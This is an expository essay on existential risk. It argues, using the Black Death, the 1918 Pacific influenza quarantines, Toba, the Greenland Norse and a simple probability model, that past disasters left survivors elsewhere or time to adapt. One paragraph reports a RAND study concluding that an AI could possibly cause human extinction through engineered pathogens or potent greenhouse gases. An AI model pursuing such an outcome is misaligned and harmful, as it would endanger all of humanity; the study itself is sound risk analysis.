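# Why existential risks differ from past hazards that left survivors or time to adapt

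## Existential risk and the argument from past disasters

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The disasters people know from history left survivors who could respond. After an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, the rest of Japan and the rest of the world were still there, and four months later scientists in Chicago published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about the dangers of such weapons. Before the first atomic bomb test, held in New Mexico three weeks before Hiroshima, some physicists had feared that a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air and ignite the whole atmosphere. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) recounts that they soon dismissed the idea. Physicists now know that it could not have happened,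 but if it had, nobody would have survived to respond.

Plagues, eruptions, wars and other hazards have killed enormous numbers of people without ending humanity. Two common explanations are that these disasters missed people who lived elsewhere, and that they came slowly or often enough for people to adjust. Some writers on existential risk argue that a hazard reaching every human at once would remove both protections, leaving no chance to recover or learn from the mistake.

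The idea that humanity could die out is fairly recent. Stories about the end of the world are as old as written history, but they usually leave a few survivors, as the Mesopotamian flood myth does. Beard and Bronson trace the idea of human extinction to several sources, including fossils that proved whole species had vanished and a growing sense that humans do not differ in kind from other animals. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), the hero watches everyone else die, mostly of plague. In 1955, Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and other prominent scientists warned in a public manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race.

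### Scope and intensity

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject much of its present vocabulary. He measures a risk along three dimensions. Scope is the size of the group at risk, intensity is how badly the outcome would affect each member, and probability is the best current estimate of how likely the outcome is. Leaving probability aside, he divides scope into three levels and intensity into two, which gives six kinds of risk.

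| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Someone steals your car | Death |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk, such as an asteroid impact that kills the species |

The examples are Bostrom's, though the last cell of his figure contains only an X and the asteroid example comes from elsewhere in the paper. He formally defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

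Harm is endurable if the people it strikes can recover from it or find ways to cope, even if it is horrific. Bostrom counts a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, among the endurable global risks because humanity could eventually recover. Harm is terminal if it destroys its targets or cripples them permanently. A life sentence is therefore terminal for the prisoner, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a people, even though the victims are still alive. The classification also depends on which group is being considered. On Bostrom's account, a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would be terminal for the cities attacked but endurable for the species.

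Bostrom uses "probability" to mean subjective probability. He counts the ignition of the atmosphere as an existential risk of 1945, and as the first human-made one, because people at the time could not rule it out.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the grid excludes genocide from existential risk by definition, because genocide destroys one people and leaves the rest of humanity. This reading of the grid is correct, and it affects how to describe past disasters. Bostrom himself mentions the annihilation of several Native American nations, which left nobody from those nations to recover. The claim that past disasters left survivors is therefore true of the species but not of many communities within it.

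In a later version of the grid, Bostrom defined existential risk as "transgenerational" in scope, meaning that it affects all the generations that could ever exist (Torres, 2015, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*). *A New Typology of Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank, objects that this mixes space and time on a single axis. For example, a survivable mutation that one person passes down to every descendant is personal in origin but transgenerational in effect, and the later grid has no cell for it. The 2002 version is more useful for comparing disasters because it separates where a hazard strikes from how long its effects last.

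### Catastrophe, extinction and survival without recovery

People often confuse three outcomes. A global catastrophe is a disaster that does severe damage worldwide, whether or not humanity can recover from it. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) write in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that wars and plagues have caused death and destruction on a global scale more than once. Human extinction has no precedent. The third outcome falls between these two, with people surviving but never recovering what they have lost.

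In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why existential catastrophe should not be defined simply as human extinction. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, because the universe will run down, so only *premature* extinction can be the catastrophe. It also would not matter in itself if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another species, provided the successors were also intelligent and sentient. She therefore revises the definition to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", but rejects that too because it leaves out outcomes that worry existential risk researchers about as much. In one of her examples, a nuclear war or pandemic reduces humanity to a small population at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never re-emerges. In another, an oppressive regime takes permanent control of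 the world.

The U.S. Congress defines existential risk more narrowly than Greaves and Bostrom do. In the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022), the term means only the potential for human extinction, while global catastrophic risk covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Greaves and Bostrom would count a permanent collapse that left ten million subsistence farmers alive as an existential catastrophe. Under the statute, the risk of such a collapse would be only a global catastrophic risk, because people would survive.

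It is also hard to tell whether an existential catastrophe has happened, even afterwards. Greaves imagines an observer shortly after a totalitarian takeover that appears permanent. If the regime falls a century later, then no existential catastrophe occurred under a definition based on actual outcomes, but the observer could not have known that. Similarly, someone living fifty years after industry collapsed could not tell whether it would return in another five hundred. Historians can therefore document past recoveries, but they can almost never establish that a surviving population will not recover.

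Greaves sets out the dispute over whether premature extinction would be very bad, or bad at all, and leaves it open. The answer depends partly on whether the absence of future happy people is a loss. The argument about past disasters does not depend on this answer, because it concerns what people can recover from and learn from.

### The disasters that shaped attitudes to risk

Bostrom gives existential risks their own category partly for historical reasons. He argues that human intuitions about danger come from long experience with dangerous animals, hostile tribes, poisonous foods, car accidents, earthquakes, epidemics and the two world wars. These kinds of disasters happened many times, and people formed their attitudes to risk by trial and error in dealing with them. None decided the long-term fate of the species, and in that respect even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of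 the great sea of life". He concludes that neither evolution nor culture has equipped people to manage a risk that would decide it. Apart from the impact of a very large comet or asteroid, humanity probably faced no significant existential risk before the middle of the twentieth century.

This history is plausible, but Bostrom offers little evidence about how attitudes to risk formed, and his list of disasters is uneven. Influenza recurs, but the accidents at Chernobyl and Bhopal each happened once, in the 1980s, and are recurrent only if one counts them as instances of industrial accidents in general. They could have shaped regulations and public opinion, but not inherited instincts. Bostrom also claims that past catastrophes have not significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness. That claim is easy to dispute, and his argument requires only the much weaker one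 that no disaster so far has ended the species or settled its future.

### The argument in five steps

Bostrom's remarks lean on repetition and have little to do with geography. With geography put in, the argument runs like this:

1. Past hazards spared people in other places.
2. They were slow or recurrent enough to allow adjustment.
3. Recovery and learning depended on at least one of these, survivors elsewhere or time to adjust.
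4. Some possible hazards would reach everyone too fast for either to help.
5. So people cannot rely on recovery and learning against those hazards.

Steps 1 and 2 describe the record, and the conclusion rests mainly on steps 3 and 4. If recovery has always needed survivors elsewhere or time, and a hazard leaves neither, then whatever made recovery possible before is missing. Recovery might still be possible if something new, such as a refuge built in advance, protected survivors as distance once did. The argument also covers only hazards that are both fast and worldwide. The chapter *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that a focus on discrete hazards is too narrow, because processes that look minor in isolation can also contribute to existential outcomes. If those processes work slowly, the five steps do not cover them.

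Each step can be tested against evidence. A plague, famine or climatic shock that struck every inhabited region at about the same time would count against the claim that past hazards spared people in other places. A pandemic that kills a small share of the population in every country is a less clear case. It reaches every country, and most people survive mainly because the disease is rarely fatal, rather than because they live far from it.

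The claim about time is easier to refute. Hiroshima is a counterexample, because the atomic bomb was new to everyone in the city and the explosion left them no time to adapt. Step 2 is therefore false as a statement about all past hazards, though it can stand as a statement about many of them. The argument still works after this correction, because step 3 requires only one of the two protections, and Hiroshima had an outside world that survived.

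A case of recovery with neither protection would weaken the argument more, as would a case in which people learned to avoid a disaster that nobody had lived through. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere come close to the second case. They examined the danger before any accident had occurred, and although it turned out to be unreal, their work shows that people can sometimes check for a catastrophe in advance. Bostrom, who rejects trial and error for existential risks, asks for this kind of foresight. Step 3 is therefore too strong unless "learning" means learning from experience.

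To refute step 4, a critic would have to show that every candidate hazard either leaves survivors or leaves time to respond. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes an attempt at this. He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for an AI to wipe out, then tried to refute it by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. They judged that the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would most likely not cause extinction. They saw communities that would isolate themselves as the chief obstacle to extinction by pathogens. But they could not rule out extinction by disease, or by industrial greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and they concluded that it would be very hard for an AI to cause extinction, but possible.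 The article is an opinion piece and does not include the calculations behind these judgements. It gives some support to the idea that dispersal protects humanity, but it does not refute step 4.

By contrast, *Extinction of the human species*, a review in the journal *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, points to cataclysms in the geological record that might have wiped out humans had they struck today. A disaster can be worldwide without being sudden, though. The 1955 manifesto predicted that a hydrogen-bomb war would kill a minority suddenly and the majority slowly, through disease. Most people would then have some time, though they might not be able to use it.

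The inference to step 5 would weaken if people could learn from experience with less harm. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that small meteor impacts help researchers estimate the probability of one large enough to cause human extinction, but he adds that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. Evidence that a small group of survivors could rebuild would also weaken the inference.

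### Reaching everyone and killing everyone

That last possibility depends on the distinction, easy to miss in step 4, between a hazard that reaches everyone and one that kills everyone. Bostrom's grid puts reach and death on separate axes, scope and intensity. Ozone thinning, for example, is global in scope but endurable in intensity.

If a pathogen infected all eight billion people alive and killed 99.99 per cent of them, about 800,000 would survive. Vermeer, in his Scientific American article, considers a few thousand people enough to revive the species eventually. To leave fewer than 3,000, the pathogen would have to kill all but one person in every 2.7 million. The total of 800,000 makes the survivors' prospects look better than they would be, because the survivors would be scattered. A city of ten million would have about a thousand, and a village of five hundred would most likely have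 none. They would still have to find one another and feed themselves, and it is harder to say whether they could restore a complex society than whether they could restore the population.

Humanity could also go extinct without any single hazard killing everyone. A nuclear war might kill most people and destroy industry, and something else might kill the scattered survivors years later. Bostrom leaves open whether humans living under stone-age conditions would resist extinction any better than other animals do.

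## Survivors in separate places

Past hazards spared people in other places, which kept the species in existence. These survivors could send food, doctors and money to the stricken area, and later they or their children could move into the emptied land. They also kept knowledge that the victims had, from farming methods to medical training.

Survivors in separate places can continue the species, send aid and preserve knowledge, but each of these requires different conditions. To stay alive, they need only to have been missed by the hazard. To send aid, they also need a ship or a road, a surplus to send and news that somebody needs it. After a worldwide disaster, a few families on a remote island could continue the species without being able to help anyone else, or even knowing that anyone else was alive. They could preserve only the knowledge they already had, and few small communities know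 how to run a power station, for example.

### Disasters and catastrophes

How much outsiders can help depends on how far the damage extends. *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay by the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli about Hurricane Katrina in 2005, defines a disaster as damaging part of a community and a catastrophe as damaging most or all of it. The Mexico City earthquake of 1985 was a disaster in this sense. It destroyed less than 2 per cent of the city's housing, and people who lost their homes moved in with friends and relatives elsewhere in the metropolitan area. Hurricane Hugo was a catastrophe for the Caribbean island of St. Croix, where it wrecked more than 90 per cent of the homes, so most families had no relatives nearby with a habitable home.

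Catastrophes also tend to strike neighbouring communities. Normally, a town hit by disaster gets help from many organisations. One fire at a Canadian plant drew 348, including 31 fire departments. After Katrina, the small cities of southern Mississippi would normally have looked to New Orleans for help, but 80 per cent of New Orleans was under water. Towns that might have sent supplies competed for them instead. People with the right training may be gone too. In some Indonesian towns, the 2004 tsunami killed nearly all the medical staff, and outsiders had to replace them.

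Quarantelli uses "catastrophe" for regional events, which are much smaller than a "global catastrophe." Help still reached the Gulf coast from farther away. But his distinction suggests that as the damaged area grows, the nearest intact community is more distant and more people need its help. If the damage covered the whole inhabited world, no intact community would be left.

However, he also found that people in a catastrophe behave much as they do in a disaster, and generally well. They seldom panic, and neighbours help one another, although organisations perform worse. Survivors inside the damaged area can therefore do some of what outsiders do, if there are enough of them and they have the resources.

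### The uneven Black Death

The Black Death, the plague that crossed Europe between 1347 and 1352, is an obvious test of step 1 because many accounts describe it as striking nearly everywhere. The historian Ole Benedictow estimated in 2005 that it killed about 60 per cent of Europeans and later raised the figure to 65 per cent, as The New York Times (2022) reported. Such estimates come mostly from places that kept good records, and historians have applied them to places that kept few or none.

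Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, looked for signs of population loss in pollen instead of written records. Medieval farming needed so much labour that a region losing half its people could not have kept all its fields under crops. Mud deposited in nearby lakes and wetlands after such a loss should therefore contain less cereal pollen and more pollen from the shrubs and trees that spread over the abandoned land.

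The researchers collected 1,634 pollen samples from 261 sites in 19 present-day countries and grouped the sites into 21 regions. They sorted the plants into cereals, pasture plants, trees and shrubs that colonise abandoned land within about ten years, and trees that take over after several decades. Because plants differ from site to site, they measured each plant's pollen against its own average at that site. They compared the century before the plague with the century after it, and resampled the data 10,000 times to judge whether a regional difference could be due to chance. They also checked the pollen results for Sweden and Poland against records of a tax paid to the pope, and both indicated that Sweden had declined and Poland had grown.

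Cereal farming contracted sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy. In central Italy, mature forest also returned. In Ireland, Iberia and much of central and eastern Europe, farming continued or expanded. The New York Times counted catastrophic changes in 7 of the 21 regions. Population density did not explain the pattern, and the researchers have no simple explanation for it.

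The method has serious gaps. Nobody can convert pollen into a number of deaths, so Izdebski and colleagues offer no replacement for Benedictow's estimate. Their samples lie 58 years apart on average, which makes it hard to separate the Black Death from later plague outbreaks. They also had too few sites in central and northern England and the Low Countries, where historians have studied the plague closely.

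The historian John Aberth, who still thinks about half of Europeans died, made two objections in The New York Times. He doubts that whole regions could have escaped when trade and migration connected them so closely. He also suggests immigrants might have taken over the farms of the dead, which would make the pollen look normal even though most of the original inhabitants had died. Izdebski replied that the recorded migrations were far too small to replace half a population. He also asked where hundreds of thousands of migrants could have come from if half the people had died everywhere.

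This argument works well against the claim that losses were uniformly 50 per cent, but less well against the possibility that a region lost a quarter of its people and made up the difference through migration and harder work. *Bucking the trend* presents pollen evidence that land use increased at Slieveanorra, an upland in the north of Ireland, after the famine and plague of the fourteenth century, but notes that the local people may still have suffered directly.

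Many Europeans survived the plague on both accounts, but for different reasons. On Benedictow's figures, about a third of Europeans survived, most of them in places the plague had reached. If the pollen evidence is right, many more survived, because the plague missed their region or did little harm there. Only the second explanation supports step 1 within Europe.

The Black Death never crossed the Atlantic, so the peoples of the Americas would have survived even if everyone in Europe had died. But their isolation also left them vulnerable to unfamiliar diseases, which Europeans brought across the ocean after 1492. Alexander Koch and colleagues (2019) estimate that the epidemics and the upheaval that came with them killed about 90 per cent of the indigenous population.

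### Influenza in the Pacific

Influenza came much closer to reaching everyone than plague did. *Paradise Locked* (McLane, 2013) puts deaths from the 1918 pandemic at 50 to 100 million, or three to five per cent of the world's people, though some estimates are as low as one per cent. In most of the world, distance gave no protection. *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) identified only one area in the South Pacific with no reported arrival of the disease by 1922, the remote Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji.

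One ship, the *Talune*, carried the influenza virus from Auckland to Fiji, Western Samoa and Tonga on its monthly supply run. Officials in Fiji quarantined the ship. When it reached Apia, the capital of Western Samoa, on 7 November 1918, the New Zealand authorities let sick passengers go ashore. About 8,500 people died there, or 22 per cent of the population, according to NZHistory's *Influenza in Samoa*. The territory's administrator, Robert Logan, refused medical help offered by American Samoa.

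American Samoa, less than 50 kilometres away, had a population of about 8,000 and recorded no deaths from the pandemic. Starting on 23 November, its government held all arriving passengers and crew for five days before letting them land. McLane rules out differences of diet, religion, climate or genetics between the two groups of Samoans and attributes the result to how the territories were run. The US Navy governed American Samoa and had no parliament or settlers to answer to. Little trade passed through, so few merchants had reason to oppose the quarantine. The navy had also left local authority with the traditional chiefs, who supported the quarantine and helped maintain it.

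Earlier quarantines had gone less well. In 1911 measles got through a strict quarantine in American Samoa and killed 24 of every 1,000 people on the main island, Tutuila. In 1913, when a quarantine against smallpox closed the port, a shipping company in Sydney complained about the lost cargo and asked for looser rules. Success in 1918 depended on warning and political circumstances as well as isolation by sea.

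McLeod and colleagues compared 11 Pacific jurisdictions, including Australia. They counted a quarantine as strict if officials monitored everyone on board a ship for at least a day before letting anyone land.

| Jurisdiction | Border control | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict | Under 10 |
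| New Zealand | None | 7.4 |
| Guam | None | 45 |
| Fiji | Partial | 52 |
| Nauru | None | 160 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | 220 |

Tonga, the eleventh, is missing from the table because its published rate of 840 per 1,000 is almost certainly a misprint. Other historical estimates of the loss there range from four to eight per cent.

Death rates were generally lower under strict quarantine, but New Zealand, which had no systematic border control, had a death rate in the same range as New Caledonia's and far below those of the other unprotected islands. Poverty, crowding and previous exposure to influenza probably account for part of the difference between jurisdictions, but McLeod and colleagues did not have the data to separate these causes. In Western Samoa, food shortages and a lack of medical care made the epidemic deadlier. Strict quarantine mostly delayed influenza,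 which reached mainland Australia in January 1919, Tasmania that August and New Caledonia in 1921. By then it was killing fewer people, perhaps because the virus had weakened.

Elsewhere, most maritime quarantines in 1918 failed. *Back to the Future*, a review of the pandemic's lessons, explains that ships carrying the virus, like the *Talune*, were hard to stop because governments often acted after the virus was ashore or admitted infected people who did not yet have symptoms.

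For step 1, the two Samoas are evidence that separation can save a whole community, but also that people may have to create that separation. They are weak evidence that separation saved the species, because 78 per cent of people survived even in Western Samoa, where the epidemic spread through the islands and the death rate was the highest known for any country or territory.

### Toba

About 74,000 years ago the Toba volcano on Sumatra produced one of the largest eruptions of the last two million years. Ash fell across South Asia, and gases spread much farther. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed that several years of volcanic winter had nearly wiped out humanity. He linked the eruption to genetic evidence that living people descend from a small ancestral population.

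Archaeologists have since found places where people seem to have lived through the Toba eruption. At Pinnacle Point, on the south coast of South Africa, Eugene Smith and colleagues (2018) found microscopic glass from Toba within layers of human occupation. People kept using the site after the glass fell, if anything more intensively. At Jwalapuram in southern India, much closer to the volcano, Michael Petraglia and colleagues (2007) found similar stone tools below and above a thick bed of Toba ash. Chad Yost and colleagues (2018) found no sign of the severe cooling that Ambrose's hypothesis requires in plant remains from the sediment of Lake Malawi in East Africa.

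The Indian evidence is the most disputed. Jwalapuram has tools but no human bones of the right age, so other archaeologists question whether *Homo sapiens* made them. People could also have abandoned the area for centuries and returned without leaving a visible gap in the layers. The evidence from the South African site is more secure, but people there lived thousands of kilometres from the volcano and had shellfish nearby.

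Archaeologists can confirm survival at these sites more easily than local extinction, because a camp would have no later remains whether its people died out after the Toba eruption or moved away. Nobody knows how many groups the eruption destroyed. The small ancestral population also has other possible explanations, such as the small number of people who left Africa.

Still, the near-extinction hypothesis has lost much of its support, and volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could end the species. Toba's gases spread over much of the world, yet conditions on the South African coast and around Lake Malawi remained livable. This supports step 1, because distance reduced the harm to people there even though it did not shield them completely.

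### The Greenland Norse

Norse farmers from Iceland settled in southern and western Greenland around 985. They never numbered more than a few thousand. They abandoned the smaller, more northerly Western Settlement in the fourteenth century and the Eastern Settlement in the fifteenth. The last written record from Norse Greenland concerns a wedding at Hvalsey church in September 1408, and it survives because the couple later lived in Iceland.

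Researchers still debate why the Norse colony in Greenland ended. Jared Diamond argued in *Collapse* (2005) that the Norse clung to cattle and European customs while the climate grew colder. But Jette Arneborg and colleagues (1999) measured isotopes in Norse bones and found that the share of food from the sea rose from around 20 per cent to around 80 per cent over the colony's history, which suggests that the settlers changed their habits a good deal. Other researchers point to falling European demand for walrus ivory, the colony's main export, and to the decline in shipping from Norway. Nobody is sure how many of the last settlers died there and how many left.

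In Bostrom's terms, the outcome was terminal for the community but endurable for the Norse as a people, who continued in Iceland and Norway. The Inuit continued in Greenland. But people elsewhere did little for the colony. No rescue is on record, and resettlement took three centuries. When the missionary Hans Egede sailed from Norway in 1721, he hoped to find descendants of the Norse but met only Inuit. If many of the Norse Greenlanders had emigrated, then people elsewhere saved them by taking them in, but the emigrants would have needed a ship to reach them.

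Distance both protected and endangered people. The plague that reached Norway in 1349 has left no trace in Norse Greenland, but the colony was so remote that a few years without ships could cut it off from iron, timber and new settlers.

### The mathematics of separate places

Spreading people across separate places makes it less likely that everyone is lost, but how much it helps depends on how independent the losses are. If each of *n* places has a probability *p* of losing everyone over some period, and one place's fate does not change the odds for another, the probability of losing all of them is *p*ⁿ. With ten places and a 1 in 10 chance of losing each, that is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

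Now add a shared cause, a single event that destroys every place together, and give it a probability *q*. All the places can be lost in two ways. Either the shared cause strikes, with probability *q*, or it does not strike, with probability 1 − *q*, and every place falls separately anyway, with probability *p*ⁿ. The probability of total loss is therefore

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ.

If the shared cause has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening (*q* = 0.001) and *p* is still 0.1, the results are as follows.

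| Number of places | Total loss, independent losses only | Total loss, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1009 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01099 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.001999 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00101 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0010000001 |

Going from one place to three cuts the risk by a factor of about 50, but going from three to ten only halves it. With ten places, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Adding another ninety places would reduce the total by less than one part in ten million, while halving *q* would cut it in half.

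These values of *p* and *q* are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But whatever their values, adding more places cannot reduce the risk of total loss below *q*. Anyone who infers from a long record of local disasters that humanity is safe is estimating *p* and leaving out *q*.

The formula also makes the strong assumption that the shared cause leaves nobody alive anywhere. Toba was a milder shared cause, which affected many places at once but left survivors in several of them. To allow for survivors, let *r* be the probability that a given place is lost when the shared cause strikes. The first term then becomes *qr*ⁿ. If *r* is 0.9, the probability that the shared cause strikes and wipes out every place is about 0.00035 with ten places and about 0.000005 with fifty. Extra places become valuable again, even though each is very likely to be lost.

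Spreading people across separate places makes survivors more likely only if the places differ in ways that affect whether the hazard harms them. If fifty towns all rely on the same harvest, one crop failure can threaten all of them. Fiji, Western Samoa and Tonga are hundreds of kilometres apart, but the same ship called at all three in 1918, so their influenza epidemics were not independent.

The formula also overstates the danger of independent losses because it treats a lost place as lost for good. Outsiders often resettle a place before the next disaster, so no survivors would remain only if all the places were lost within a short time of one another. Resettlement gives no protection against a shared cause, which destroys them at nearly the same time.

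### Wide ranges in the fossil record

Palaeontologists can test whether a wide geographic range protects species, because the fossil record includes both ordinary times and mass extinctions. Species ordinarily disappear one by one, mostly for local reasons, but in a mass extinction many disappear together, often because of a worldwide change in climate or ocean chemistry.

In *Background and Mass Extinctions* (1986), David Jablonski studied marine bivalves and snails from the end of the Cretaceous period, 66 million years ago. In ordinary times, species with wide ranges survived better, and so did the genera (groups of closely related species) they belonged to. In the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, having wide-ranging species no longer helped a genus survive. But a genus had better odds if its species together covered a large area, even when each lived in only a small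 part of it.

In *The Effect of Geographic Range on Extinction Risk During Background and Mass Extinction*, Jonathan Payne and Seth Finnegan (2007) extended the test to about 500 million years of fossils from animals that lived on the sea floor. They found that for most of that time, genera with wide ranges were more likely to survive, even after accounting for each genus's abundance and number of species. Range made less difference than usual during mass extinctions. They attribute this to worldwide disturbances, which strike animals with similar bodies and habits wherever they live.

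These results fit the version of the formula in which a shared cause leaves each place some chance of survival. A wide geographic range gave less protection in the worst events, but in Jablonski's data it still gave some. The studies do not support the claim that dispersal is useless against a global hazard.

Jablonski's result applies only loosely to humans. It depends on the difference between a species' range and its genus's range, but *Homo* has only one living species, so the two ranges are the same. Humans also live from the Arctic to the tropics and can adapt in ways that clams cannot. But most people now depend on supplies from elsewhere, whereas a genus of snails could survive as a few scattered populations that did not need one another. The argument about existential risk also concerns much faster events than the catastrophes that a fossil genus could pass through over thousands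 of years.

### How connection changes the odds

Places that were isolated in 1918 are much less isolated now. By 2009 commercial airlines served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, which made timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them, according to *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories*. *Quarantine for pandemic influenza control at the borders of small island nations* gives a more hopeful assessment, on the grounds that a new virus will probably enter a small country through a single airport or seaport, which the country can control.

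The COVID-19 pandemic gave some support to the hope that remote populations could escape a global outbreak. Samoa, Tonga and Kiribati closed their borders in 2020 and avoided widespread local transmission until early 2022, when vaccines were available. Air travel had made the islands easier to reach, but their governments could stop flights once they had warning. If the virus had spread unnoticed for months, they would have had no reason to close their borders in time.

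Dependence on imported food can also expose a place to disease. One or more volcanic eruptions around 1345 brought cold summers and poor harvests to southern Europe, according to *Volcanic eruptions set off a chain of events*, the University of Cambridge's account of research by Martin Bauch and Ulf Büntgen. Venice, Genoa and Pisa averted starvation by importing grain from around the Sea of Azov in 1347, but the grain ships most likely carried the fleas that brought the Black Death. Bauch thinks Milan and Rome probably escaped the plague because they did not need the imports. Pollen evidence of heavy losses in central Italy casts some doubt on his claim about Rome, although the city could have fared differently from the surrounding countryside.

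Many countries now depend on such imports. Japan's agriculture ministry estimated that domestic production supplied only 38 per cent of the country's calories in the 2023 fiscal year. If a hazard ruined harvests in the main exporting countries or stopped the ships, people in importing countries could go hungry without the hazard reaching them. Most of them might survive by rationing food, eating less meat and planting different crops, but distance from the original damage would no longer be enough to keep them safe.

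In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that such connections now prevent a country from collapsing alone, because its neighbours would support it or take it over. Any future collapse, he wrote, will be global. By collapse he meant a rapid loss of social and political complexity, which does not imply extinction. His prediction is also stronger than the evidence supports. Since he wrote, central government in Somalia has broken down for years at a time, while the surrounding states continued and none absorbed the country. This suggests that a country can still collapse alone, though a global collapse remains possible.

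The usual reply to worries about connection is that it also brings aid and warning. Tainter himself counts help from neighbours among the things that prevent a single country from collapsing. Warning was important in the 1918 influenza pandemic. American Samoa had no telegraph cable, but it had naval radio, and newspapers around the world had described the pandemic before it struck Auckland. In April 2009, when the World Health Organization declared an emergency over a new strain of influenza in Mexico, it asked Pacific countries to start monitoring influenza-like illness if they were not already doing so.

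A community can stay informed by radio while it keeps people out, but it is harder to bring in goods without contact with the people who deliver them. McLeod and colleagues suggest that islands could continue trading in a pandemic if crews stayed on board and health officials monitored the workers who handled the cargo. Tonga's experience in 2022 shows the difficulty. After an undersea volcano damaged the islands in January, foreign ships brought relief supplies, and within weeks the country went into lockdown because two port workers had tested positive for COVID-19.

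In the formula, connection can both lower *p* and raise *q*. Suppose aid and warning halve each place's own risk, from 0.1 to 0.05, while closer ties double the probability of a shared disaster, from 0.001 to 0.002. The average number of places lost out of ten falls from about 1.0 to 0.5, but the probability of losing all ten doubles. Over most periods, people in the connected world would see fewer communities destroyed and could easily conclude that everyone had become safer.

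## Time to adapt

People can adapt to a hazard between the first warning and its arrival, while it lasts, or before it returns. Adapting means changing their behaviour, institutions or biology in a way that reduces the harm. American Samoa, for example, kept influenza out in 1918 because its government learned of the disease before an infected ship arrived. Many hazards allow plenty of time at one of these stages and very little at another.

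| Hazard | Warning | Duration | Interval before it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Seconds at most | Minutes | Decades to centuries |
| Plague in a European city after 1348 | Days to months, if travellers brought news | Months | Often about ten years |
| Impact of a very large asteroid | Possibly decades, if astronomers spot it | Hours for the impact, years for its effects on climate | Tens of millions of years |

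People can do little in the minutes an earthquake lasts, but they can build stronger houses before the next one. They would have to rely on warning before a very large asteroid hit, because few or no people would be left to prepare for a second impact.

The Black Death often killed people within a week of infection, but it took about five years to cross Europe, so towns late on its route had years of warning. If plague had reached every town on the same day, none would have had that warning, however long the pandemic lasted. In past disasters, then, people had some of their time to adapt because they were far from where the disaster began. A hazard that struck everywhere at once would leave neither that time nor survivors elsewhere.

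### How fast people can change

Behaviour can change within hours. In Boccaccio's *Decameron*, written after the plague of 1348, ten young people leave Florence to shelter in a villa outside it. Institutions usually take longer, because people have to agree on rules, pay for them and enforce them. But emergency rules can come quickly. Florence restricted travellers and goods as early as 1348, according to *Osler and the Infected Letter*, a history of disease carried by mail.

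Genetic adaptation is much slower. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, tracked gene variants in the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and found strong evidence of natural selection at 479 places in the genome. The median selection coefficient, roughly the advantage a variant gives its carriers in each generation, was 0.86 per cent. With that advantage, a variant would take about 94 generations, or some 2,600 years, to rise from 10 to 20 per cent of the gene copies in a population. One of the most strongly favoured variants, which raises the risk of coeliac disease and presumably protected against some infection, had a coefficient of 4.4 per cent, but still took about 4,000 years to rise from almost nothing to 20 per cent.

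Genetic adaptation also involves more deaths than adapting through behavior. People can survive by leaving a city or obeying a quarantine, but a population adapts genetically only because people without the helpful variant die or have fewer children. A survivor may develop immunity to a disease within weeks, but their children do not inherit it.

### Quarantine in Ragusa

Ragusa, now Dubrovnik in Croatia, was a small trading republic on the Adriatic. The plague of 1348 may have killed two-thirds of the city's people, according to *Fairer and healthier world for everyone* (Lukežić and Polašek, 2021). In 1363 the city refused entry to anyone from Italy. *Between Plague and Trade* (Marinković and Strunje, 2023) explains that the republic could not keep up such bans because it lived by trade.

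On 27 July 1377 Ragusa's Great Council decided to let travellers from places with plague enter the city if they first spent 30 days in isolation nearby. Any resident who visited them had to stay for 30 days too, and so did anyone who brought them food without permission, as *Learning from the past in the COVID-19 era* recounts. The rule depended on incubation, the idea that a person could carry the disease for some time before looking ill. Nobody in Ragusa knew what caused plague, and Alexandre Yersin did not identify the bacterium until 1894. But the council could see that the disease arrived with travellers and that waiting would reveal who was sick.

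This decree came 29 years after the first outbreak. Ragusa added a permanent Health Office in 1390, and other ports developed the system further. *Preventive Measures against Pandemics from the Beginning of Civilization to Nowadays* reports that Venice opened a permanent plague hospital on an island in 1423 and lengthened the isolation period to 40 days in 1448, and that Genoa adopted the Venetian system in 1467. *Osler and the Infected Letter* credits Marseille with a 40-day rule as early as 1383.

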